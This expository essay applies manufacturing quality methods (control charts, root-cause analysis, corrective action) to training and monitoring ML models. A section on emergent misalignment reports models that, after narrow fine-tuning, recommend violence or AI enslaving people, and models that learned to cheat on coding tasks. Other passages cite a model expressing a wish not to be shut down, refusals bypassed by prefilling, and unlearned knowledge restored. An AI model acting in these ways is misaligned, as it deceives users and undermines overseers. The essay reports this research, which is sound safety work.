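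Suppose that scores in mathematics and coding usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A run that is two standard deviations high in mathematics and two low in coding is within both limits, but it is very unusual. Chang and Ghafariasl describe a chart for this, Hotelling's *T*², which measures how far a whole set of scores is from its average after allowing for correlation:

*T*² = (*x* − *μ*)′ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

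Here *x* is the list of scores, *μ* the list of averages and Σ the table of variances and covariances. The odd run has a *T*² of 40, while a run two standard deviations high in both subjects has 4.4. A limit with the usual false-alarm rate would be about 11.8. With 40 scores, Σ has 820 separate entries, and ten runs are too few even to calculate *T*². The developer would have to combine scores or choose a handful in advance.

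Changing recipes are a familiar problem in factories that make a few parts of one kind and then switch to another. Chang and Ghafariasl explain that such a factory can plot each part's difference from its target, divided by the usual standard deviation for its type:

*z* = (measured value − target)/standard deviation

Different products can then share a chart. The method works if the factory knows the target and has grouped products with similar variation. This is realistic for the X-ray company, because its quarterly models differ mainly in their data. A developer that changes the architecture, data and hardware together cannot assume that the variation stays the same. A trained model also has no target dimension on a drawing, so someone has to predict what a normal run would score and use that as the target.

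Repeated runs can also be less independent than they look. If a developer fine-tunes one pretrained model with 20 seeds, the chart will show how much fine-tuning varies but not how much pretrained models vary, just as 20 parts cut from one steel bar don't show how bars differ. A developer usually does the largest pretraining runs only once and so can't calculate a moving range for them.

### Forecasts as a substitute for repeat runs

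Scaling laws might supply the missing target. A scaling law is an empirical formula, fitted to small models, that predicts how a larger model will perform. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models of up to one billion weights to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion. The forecast was off by 0.2% of the true score for one set of automatically written questions and by 38.6% for a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast of the average score across all 30 tasks was off by 2.3%.

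Some of the error came from the scoring method. A small model may get almost every mathematics problem wrong while slowly giving more probability to the right answers, and accuracy does not reflect that progress. When Heineman and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead, the error for the mathematics problems fell from 38.6% to 5.9%. Forecasts improved for 73% of the benchmarks but became much worse for a few.

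Heineman and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate ordinary variation with less compute. They trained 20 models of one billion weights, changing the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmark scores that varied most between these runs were largely the ones that varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. A single run can therefore indicate which scores are noisy. However, the two kinds of variation may differ in size, and checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and the effects of any early accident.

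The limits would have to allow for errors in the forecast as well as variation between runs. Suppose the forecast for a large model is 60%, similar forecasts usually miss the average run by 2 percentage points, and individual runs vary around that average by 0.4. If both figures are treated as standard deviations, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 0.4²), or about 2.04 points, and limits set at three standard deviations are roughly 54% and 66%. Limits this wide would catch a badly broken run but not a loss of 3 points. A score of 50% could mean that something went wrong in the run or that the scaling law doesn't hold for such a large model, and the developer would need other evidence to decide between the two.

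Forecasts are weakest for abilities that small models lack entirely. Heineman and colleagues note that on some benchmarks, models stay at chance level until training uses a lot of computing power. Forecasts also cover only what someone chose to measure, so they cannot provide limits for unexpected behaviour.

A large run produces many measurements while it is under way, including the loss at every step. Van der Wal and colleagues tried something close to control charting within a run. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint with a few statistics and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five stages. Two poor runs departed from the usual sequence of stages long before their scores fell. Stages learned from models with 31 million to 160 million weights also picked out the poor runs at 410 million, which suggests that small runs can help define normal behaviour for larger ones.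 But a good statistical fit was fairly easy to obtain with only ten large runs, two of them very poor. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much of the cost.

### Control charts on models already in use

Researchers have mostly proposed control charts for finished models. A finished model's weights are fixed, so a change in its performance must come from something else, such as the patients, the scanners or how doctors treat people. An alarm may be a good reason to retrain the model, but it does not mean anything went wrong in the original training. A year without alarms also does not show that the next training run will produce a good model. The X-ray company would need one chart for its training process and a separate one for each hospital.

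Feng and colleagues, who imagined the program that forecasts drops in blood pressure, proposed that hospitals set up units to do this monitoring. Their example of a special cause is a new guideline for treating low blood pressure. When doctors change what they prescribe, a patient's medication history no longer predicts future blood pressure the way the program learned. A hospital can chart the program's inputs, the outcomes, or the relationship between them. Inputs are available immediately, while outcomes may take months, but a change in the inputs does not necessarily make the forecasts worse.

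The choice of chart affects how quickly a hospital notices a problem. Feng and colleagues recommend Shewhart's chart for isolated errors and other methods for lasting shifts. One of these, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up deviations so that many small ones in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, a Shewhart chart of single values with limits at three standard deviations takes about 44 points on average to detect the shift. A typical CUSUM chart takes about ten, with no more false alarms.

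*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) applies both charts to medical images. The researchers, from the FDA and two American universities, wanted to detect images that a model was not meant to receive, such as a knee X-ray sent to a program for chest X-rays. Simple statistics such as average brightness did not separate chest X-rays from other images, so the researchers used a neural network to turn each image into a list of features and charted how far each list was from the average for normal images.

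The method classified 99.5% of images correctly in the chest X-ray task and 91.3% in a task with CT scans taken at different angles. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, Zamzmi and colleagues raised the share of wrong images from 0–1% to 3–5%. The method detected the change within two days, which is fast for a difference of a few images a day. But a knee X-ray looks very different from a chest X-ray, and subtler changes, such as a gradual increase in older patients, may be harder to detect. The study monitored only the inputs, so it did not measure whether a diagnostic model's errors increased.

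Charting the errors themselves can mislead, because a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to judge it, a problem pump makers do not face. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without help, and follow-up appointments prevent 15 of those returns. The hospital sees 25 returns and concludes that only 25% of the warnings were right, when the proper figure is 40%. As doctors come to trust the program and prevent more returns, its apparent accuracy falls, and the chart may give an alarm even though the predictions are no worse.

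One solution is to assign follow-up appointments to some patients at random, and another is to adjust the records for how doctors chose whom to treat. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures in simulations and found that the choice of data and performance measure made a considerable difference. Similarly, if doctors order further scans mainly for patients whom an X-ray classifier flags, many of the fractures it misses will never be recorded.

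Setting the limits also takes data. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) improves an earlier method that charts the gradient, the same list of sensitivities that guides training. After an ideal fit, the gradient averages zero over the training data. If it moves away from zero on new cases, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, possibly before the error rate rises. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the earlier method needed well over 1,000 cases kept out of training. The new method calculates the limits by repeatedly resampling the training data, so the developer can use all of it to fit the model.

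Hospitals had made little use of such methods in 2024, when Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025). Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common form of monitoring was to manually compare the program's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. Several obstacles had little to do with statistics: staff lacked time, users did not consistently record errors, and some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products.

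## Root cause: whether a learned behaviour can be traced to one

When a control chart gives an alarm, someone still has to find out what changed. Feng and colleagues want hospitals to investigate the root cause of an alarm before deciding whether anything needs correcting. BD's investigators traced free-flowing pumps to broken posts, and the broken posts to a process that weakened the plastic. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has no broken part to inspect, and a sceptic can argue that its behaviour comes from all of the data and every training step at once.

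### Three tests for a root cause

The U.S. Department of Energy (1993) defined root causes as the fundamental causes without which an event would not have happened and whose correction prevents it from recurring. Paradies (2019), who helped develop a commercial investigation method, adds that management must be able to fix the cause. Together these give three tests:

1. Without the cause, the fault would not have occurred.
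2. The organisation can control the cause.
3. Removing the cause prevents the fault from recurring.

A cause can meet one test for a root cause but not another. Gravity is necessary for every accident with a dropped pump, but no manufacturer can remove it. Replacing a cracked post would have prevented one overdose without protecting the next patient. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) distinguishes a direct cause, the immediate event or condition behind an incident, from a root cause, whose correction would prevent "the same or similar incidents".

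Faults that come at a rate need a weaker version of the third test, and Paradies supplies one by accepting a fix that significantly reduces the likelihood of recurrence. The effect of a suspected cause *C* is then

P(fault | the process as it is) − P(fault | the same process without *C*)

For a trained model, "the process" can mean the whole training recipe or one finished model. The probability covers the training runs the developer might have done in the first case and the answers that model might give in the second.

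Random seeds show why the recurrence test is needed. If a model fails with one seed and passes with another, the seed meets the first two tests. But later models will need new seeds, and some of those will fail too. The Department of Energy treats bad weather similarly. It includes weather in its list of cause codes, with a note that weather is what happened rather than why, and directs investigators to ask whether the facility's designers allowed for it. By the same reasoning, the root cause of the model's failure is whatever makes the training recipe so sensitive to its seed.

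### The five whys and the cause-and-effect diagram

Taiichi Ohno made the "five whys" central to Toyota's production system. Investigators ask why a problem happened, then why *that* happened, and continue until about the fifth answer, which they treat as the root cause. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) gives an example from a hospital where a patient received someone else's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband, because the patient wasn't wearing one. The ward's wristband printer had broken because of a label jam, which resulted from poor product design.

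A cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone or Ishikawa diagram, covers a wider range of causes than the five whys. The problem goes at the fish's head, and each bone is a category of possible cause. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes using the two methods together, with investigators first choosing the categories and then using the five whys to fill in each one. Feng and colleagues drew such a diagram for a drop in the accuracy of their blood-pressure program, and grouped the possible causes into changes in the outcomes, in the inputs and in the relationship between them. For a training run, the bones might be data, labels, architecture, settings, software and hardware.

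Both methods produce candidate causes without testing them. Card shows that different teams can reach very different root causes for the same medicine error. A second team could skip the label jam and end at the hospital's careless purchasing of equipment it considered non-clinical. A third could start from two patients with similar names in one room and end at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the incident had 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that found only one or two would have identified less than 3% of them.

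Card also disputes that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. If a nurse could not give a medicine without first scanning the wristband, it would hardly matter why wristbands go missing. For a developer, this is a reason to check a chatbot's output as well as investigate its training.

According to NSF, teams using the five whys stop asking when the answer lies outside their own knowledge. A factory team can then call in an expert, such as a metallurgist. Engineers asking why a model's weights came out as they did may soon reach a question that no expert can answer without an experiment.

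### Objections from safety science

Hospitals adopted root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and healthcare researchers were criticising it long before anyone applied it to language models. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object first to the name, which implies that an incident can be traced back along a single chain of events to one cause or a few.

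In one reported case, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

Peerally and colleagues object, among other things, that hospital investigators often lack training, face deadlines of 45 or 60 days, and may stop at a cause that suits everyone. A better-run investigation would avoid these faults. Other objections concern the incidents. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, cites evidence that investigators in those services rarely find root causes, and an argument that the method is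 poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", because a serious failure needs several faults at once. The essay *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this argument to investigations of website outages, where engineers often simplify the causes because they want to finish quickly.

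Cook's objection is a good argument against looking for a single root cause, but it doesn't invalidate the three tests. If every contributor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so all of them pass the first test. Removing one may not prevent a recurrence, however, because the remaining contributors may combine with something new. The Global Harmonization Task Force already tells device makers to look for more than one root cause, so the objection applies more to how companies often investigate than to the written guidance.

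The tests work less well when causes are redundant. If 500 wrongly labelled X-rays teach a classifier to ignore a certain fracture, and 250 would have been enough, removing any one image, or even 100, does not correct the fault. Each image therefore fails the first test even though the images together caused the fault, so investigators have to test them as a group.

### Loss spikes

Spikes in the training loss are a convenient test of these ideas, because engineers can see exactly when one starts and can return to a checkpoint from just before it. In 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported about 20 spikes in the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not spike again at that point.

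A loss spike in PaLM's training required both particular batches of data and a particular state of the model. To test whether the data alone had caused it, Google's engineers took the batches from around the spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint. No spike appeared. PaLM's training was exactly reproducible from any checkpoint, so hardware noise could not explain the difference.

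Skipping the batches was therefore a correction, because it removed one of two necessary conditions for one spike, and the next spike involved different batches. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested this more directly on models with up to 1.4 billion weights, using high learning rates to provoke instability. When they skipped the batches that set off a spike and restored the earlier state of the optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes), more spikes soon followed. They concluded that the underlying fault was in the weights and the optimizer's state.

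The data could still strongly affect the loss at the moment of failure. At the peak of one spike, the model had to predict "ery" after a passage ending in "The Command". The loss on that token was 610, compared with perhaps 3 or 4 for a typical token in such a model. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. An investigator who looked only at the data might have blamed the spike on an odd word in a passage about a war commemoration.

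*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training the Ling language models, similarly attributes spikes to what is typically an interaction between the data and the state of the optimizer. When a spike starts, the training program skips the update and puts the same data back into a later batch, which would make little sense if the data were bad.

Several groups have looked for what makes a model susceptible to spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports experiments on several possible causes, like those listed on a fishbone diagram. Spikes appeared with several different shufflings of the data, but not in models with fewer than ten layers. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and worsened the final loss. *SPAM* (2025) found sudden jumps in the gradient, which accompany jumps in the loss, across different architectures,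 model sizes and datasets, so a single bad dataset is also an unlikely explanation.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes loss spikes to the way Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales its steps. In ordinary gradient descent near a minimum with curvature *λ*, each step multiplies the remaining error by (1 − *ηλ*), where *η* is the learning rate. If *λ* exceeds 2/*η*, the error grows with every step. Adam also divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When gradients shrink, this average shrinks too and the steps become larger relative to the gradients, which can push training over the limit. In a small model with seven spikes, each spike matched a sustained period above a limit of this kind. Making old gradients fade from the average faster reduced the spikes, as expected under this explanation.

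Chen and colleagues found a different mechanism for a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates for good. A language model's last layer gives each possible token a score *z*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Adam makes the average score drift over time. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. But large models usually train with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Two tokens with scores of 3.2 and 3.9 should have probabilities in a ratio of about 1 to 2. If both scores drift up by 256, they become 259.2 and 259.9. Between 256 and 512 the format can store only even numbers, so both scores round to 260 and the model treats the tokens as equally likely.

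When Chen and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the last layer, all five runs stayed stable over the period tested, even though the scores still grew. The runs were also stable when they kept 16-bit numbers but replaced Adam in that layer with a simpler optimizer. The runs failed when the layer used both Adam and 16-bit numbers. Drift and rounding therefore both pass the first test for a root cause, as Cook would expect. Nobody can say what percentage of the failure each caused, because removing either one prevents it entirely. A developer can choose between the two fixes by comparing the resources they need, and Chen and colleagues note that the 32-bit fix needs more.

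All of this evidence comes from small models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spikes in larger ones at normal learning rates may differ. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of models that includes one with 375 billion weights, still described spikes as a recurring problem. The spikes continued late into training, and the size of the gradient gave little warning of them. *ZClip* (2025) cites a model with 65 billion weights whose spikes added 30 days to its training.

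### Emergent misalignment

A loss spike is a fault in the training process and usually ends within a few steps. Tracing a finished model's behaviour to a root cause is harder, and the best-studied case surprised the researchers who found it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

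Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so the security holes mattered. But insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the researchers changed the users' requests to say the code was for a class on computer security. The cause was therefore insecure code *in a setting where supplying it was deceptive*. Repeating 500 examples instead of using 6,000 different ones weakened the effect, although the number of training steps was the same, so no small set of examples was responsible.

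In 2025, Anthropic found a similar pattern in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Learning to cheat led to broader misbehaviour, but much less when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad data. The one that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to the words of morally dubious characters. The original model gave misaligned answers when they artificially increased this "toxic persona" feature, and a misaligned model misbehaved less when they reduced it.

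Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found something comparable in a smaller open model. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and normal answers, and removed that component from the model's activity as it ran. Removing a component calculated from one misaligned model also suppressed misbehaviour in models trained on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

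An investigator could trace the chatbot's harmful advice through at least two chains of causes. Both start with the persona feature being too active. In the first, fine-tuning made it too active because the examples were covertly harmful, and those examples got into the training data because nobody reviewed them. In the second, fine-tuning could increase the feature only because it already existed, and it existed because the pretraining data included a great many villains.

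The feature is the weakest candidate for a root cause. It is part of the mechanism, and changing it changes the behaviour, but the same is true of the weakened plastic in the Alaris pump. Suppressing the feature in one model would not stop the next batch of bad data from increasing it in another.

The fine-tuning data passes all three tests for a root cause if the fault is "this model became misaligned". The model would not have become misaligned without the bad examples, and the developer can remove them and review future data. If the fault is "narrow training can make our models broadly misaligned", removing one dataset does not prevent recurrence, because training on bad medical advice can also cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code did. The pretrained model is then a better candidate for the root cause.

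Some direct evidence suggests that the pretrained model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use this activity to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning. This helps explain why the misbehaviour is so uneven, though it does not prove that the earlier activity was the cause. They also tried different learning-rate schedules to find a fine-tuned model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage. They found no strong examples, so changing the schedule is probably not a remedy.

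Different organisations may control different possible causes. When a company fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, the company controls the fine-tuning data and OpenAI controls the pretraining. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Hospitals often handle it badly by taking responsibility for faults that only an equipment supplier could fix.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

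Data attribution tries to calculate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The direct method is to remove an example, train again and compare the two models, but nobody can do that for every example in a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017) revived an older statistical tool, the influence function, to estimate the result without retraining. If a model has *n* training examples and its weights minimise the average loss, then removing example *z* changes the loss on a test case by approximately

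(1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, *g*(test) is the gradient on the test case, and *H* describes how the average gradient changes with the weights. A positive result means that removing the example would raise the loss on the test case, so the example was helping.

A model with one weight *w* shows how the estimate works. It guesses *w* for every number in a list, and its loss on a number *z* is ½(*w* − *z*)², so the best *w* is the average. If ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14, the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9 and *H* is 1, so the estimated change in *w* from removing it is −9/10, or −0.9. The average of the other nine is 4, so the actual change is −1.

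In large networks, unlike in this example, *H* is too big to compute in full. It has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a slightly different run can end with very different weights. Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks.

Researchers usually check influence estimates by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the estimated influences to predict the new model's output. They then measure how well the predictions rank the real outputs, where a perfect ranking scores 1. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) reported that for large networks, most existing methods' predictions correlated only weakly with the retrained models' outputs. Their own method, MAGIC, came close to a perfect score in the cases they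 tested, including the fine-tuning of a language model. MAGIC works backward through every step of one training run, which requires a lot of computation, and it treats the run's random choices as fixed.

This check takes too much compute at the scale of pretraining. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion weights. For a response expressing a wish not to be shut down, the most influential passages for a small model mostly shared words with the response, while those for the largest model shared themes, such as an AI with a survival instinct. Influence was spread over many passages. Chang and colleagues at Google (2024) searched 160 billion tokens of text for the passages that taught facts to a model with 8 billion weights. As a partial check, they trained the model for one more step on a passage and measured whether the fact became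 more probable. Passages chosen by their method raised the probability more than those from a keyword search. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, so a passage can evidently help teach a model a fact without stating it.

Li and colleagues (2024) were more negative. In their tests on language models, influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changing the weights does not reliably change behaviour. Attribution seems useful for deciding which data to investigate, but so far it is poor evidence on its own that an example caused a behaviour.

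Ordinary variation between runs also limits what any method can find. For example, an X-ray classifier's sensitivity might vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, while removing one image might change the average by 0.01 points. With *m* runs that include the image and *m* that don't, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/*m*). The company would need 20,000 runs of each kind to make the effect twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed attributing the whole distribution of outcomes over runs instead of the output of one model.

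### Changing anything changes everything

Sceptics' best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google. A trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one alters how the model uses all the others. They extended the principle to settings, data selection and practically any other adjustment.

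Removing one input from a model and retraining can change the weight on another input, even if that input's data is unchanged. Suppose a patient's risk is *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ is breathing rate and *x*₂ is heart rate, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. A model trained on both gives each a weight of 1. If the breathing sensor fails and engineers retrain the model without its data, the weight on heart rate rises to 1.8, because heart rate now also stands in for breathing rate.

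The principle is a serious warning about remedies, because a fix for one behaviour may affect others, but it is a weaker argument against finding causes. The two groups of training runs in an experiment need to differ only in the suspected cause and in chance. Any consistent difference in the results is then an effect of that cause, even if the cause also changed everything else inside the model. Medical researchers test drugs in the same way, although a drug may affect every organ in the body. A change that alters every weight can also leave most scores within their ordinary range, and a developer who has charted that range can see which scores moved outside it.

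The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and how often the fault occurs. If removing all the images from one hospital lowers the classifier's sensitivity by a full percentage point, a handful of runs in each group should show it. Intermittent faults need more runs. If a fault appeared in three of ten runs, nine clean runs after removing a suspected cause are weaker evidence than they look. If the change had done nothing, the chance that all three faults would fall among the first ten of the 19 runs is 120/969, or about 12%. The developer would need 16 clean runs to bring this below 5%.

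Fine-tuning runs take little enough compute for experiments of this kind, which is why researchers learned so much about emergent misalignment so quickly. Pretraining experiments are possible with moderately sized models. Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. For the largest models, a developer can repeat a few hundred steps from a checkpoint, as Google did with PaLM, but has to assume that causes established in smaller models also apply to larger ones.

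These experiments have mostly identified process conditions: a number format combined with an optimizer, a setting that makes insecure code deceptive, or a kind of text that is common in pretraining. That is normal in factories too, where the root cause of a rough tube may be a missing cleaning step rather than a particular speck of metal. A search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour can miss such conditions. If a classifier misses children's fractures because its training images all came from adults, attribution can rank the adult images by influence, but it cannot score children's images that were not in the training set.

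The company can test that explanation by adding children's X-rays and training the model again. Under the Global Harmonization Task Force's guidance, a failure to act counts as a cause only if there was already a requirement to act. The company can therefore record "no images of children" as the root cause only if it was already required to include such images. That requirement can come from a regulation, a standard, a reasonable expectation or the company's own procedures.

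## Corrective action: fixing a model and preventing recurrence

Adding children's X-rays to the training data may stop the company's next classifier from missing children's fractures, but 500 hospitals are still using the current one. The company needs a correction to protect children at those hospitals now, and a corrective action to keep the fault out of later classifiers.

### Sorting the remedies

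The quickest remedies don't change the model's weights. In a rollback, the developer puts the previous version back into service. An output filter is a second program that checks each answer and blocks the bad ones. The developer of a chatbot can change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The X-ray company could ask hospitals to send all children's images to a radiologist. These are all corrections, because the same training recipe could produce the same fault again.

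The advantage of a rollback over a repair is that the developer already knows from months of use how the old version behaves. But a rollback also brings back every fault the new version had fixed.

A corrective action has to change something the developer will use again, such as the data, the settings, the release procedure or the reward signal (the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise). The change also has to address the cause of the failure. If the classifier fails on toddlers and the company adds 5,000 X-rays of teenagers, it has changed the data but probably left the cause in place.

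Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the weights and can stop a behaviour in every copy of the model. It is a corrective action if the product is each answer, since it removes the cause of future bad answers. If the product is the set of weights, fine-tuning is rework, like replating a part whose coating came out too thin, and the next set of weights will need it again. The second reading is more useful to a developer that trains new models regularly, because under the first it could record the problem as fixed while its training recipe was still faulty. Adding the fine-tuning examples to the standard recipe would be a corrective action on either reading.

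The Global Harmonization Task Force lets a manufacturer correct a nonconformity without addressing its cause if the nonconformity carries little risk or is unlikely to recur. A model developer can seldom use the second reason, because the same weights will process similar questions again and a fault in them will almost certainly recur. The developer therefore has to argue that the fault does little harm.

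### Whether removed behaviour comes back

Fine-tuning can fix a model quickly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied emergent misalignment, restored normal behaviour in a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples. But such repairs may be shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests starts with something like "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows. If someone supplies the opening words of a helpful answer instead, the model often continues it. Later fine-tuning can also undo the change to those first tokens.

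Model editing aims for a much smaller, more local change than training makes. Meng and colleagues (2022) found a layer where a language model seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location, and changed that layer's weights so that the model placed the tower in Rome. However, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where a fact seemed to be stored did not help predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that engineers have found the cause of a behaviour.

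Edits also work less well than early tests suggested. Those tests gave the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while grading the later ones. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under conditions closer to ordinary use and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The methods failed badly when they made 1,000 edits one after another, a number that a developer correcting individual complaints could easily reach.

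The goal of unlearning is to produce the model that training would have produced without certain data. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this exactly. The developer splits the data, trains a separate model on each subset and combines the models' answers. To remove one patient's X-ray, for example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Factories keep recalls small in a similar way, by making small lots and recording which components went into each.

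For large language models, developers mostly use approximate unlearning methods, which train the model to do badly on the unwanted material. These methods may hide knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the models retained 83%.

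Rounding explains much of this. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both round to 0.2, so compression erases the change.

Deliberate attempts to restore removed knowledge can succeed with very little effort. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that one leading method had removed. This matters more when a developer publishes the weights, because it can't control what others do with them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can retest the model after every compression and every round of fine-tuning.

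Corrections made in the original training data seem to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models treated after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Applying the method to a finished model would also mean repeating the pretraining, so it is mainly useful for the next model.

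### When a fix does harm elsewhere

A developer can check a remedy for side effects, as the Task Force asks, and still miss the harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more.

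Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. After users complained about the tool, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the previous model. Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

Nobody can list the abilities that one sentence in a prompt will affect, so the check can catch only the problems its tests cover. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt.

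An overall score can also hide harm when it rises. Suppose the X-ray company retrains its classifier and tests both versions on the same 1,000 images. The old version reads 900 correctly and the new one 930:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version fixes 60 errors and makes 30 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. The net gain of 30 is about 3.2 times its standard error of √90, which is too large to put down to chance. But 30 of the new version's 70 errors, or 43%, are on images that the old version read correctly.

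New errors are worse than old ones for people who have learned when to trust a program, because they have stopped checking the cases where the new errors occur. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can therefore make a program more accurate and still make the people using it perform worse.

Retraining would cause some negative flips even without the fix. If the company retrained the old recipe with a new seed and saw 25 flips in each direction, ordinary variation between runs would account for most of the 30. If the two versions made their errors independently, the expected number of negative flips would be higher still, at 63 (0.9 × 0.07 × 1,000). *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie et al., 2021) found negative flips throughout a standard collection of language tests when one model replaced another.

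### Reducing negative flips

One way to reduce negative flips is to train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Plain imitation would copy the old model's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, therefore gave extra weight to the examples that the old model had got right. For each training example *x*, their method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty(*x*) = (*α* + *β* × *c*(*x*)) × distance(new output, old output)

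Here *c*(*x*) is 1 if the old model was right about *x* and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* and *β* set how strongly the new model imitates the old one. Too strong a penalty would keep the new model from improving.

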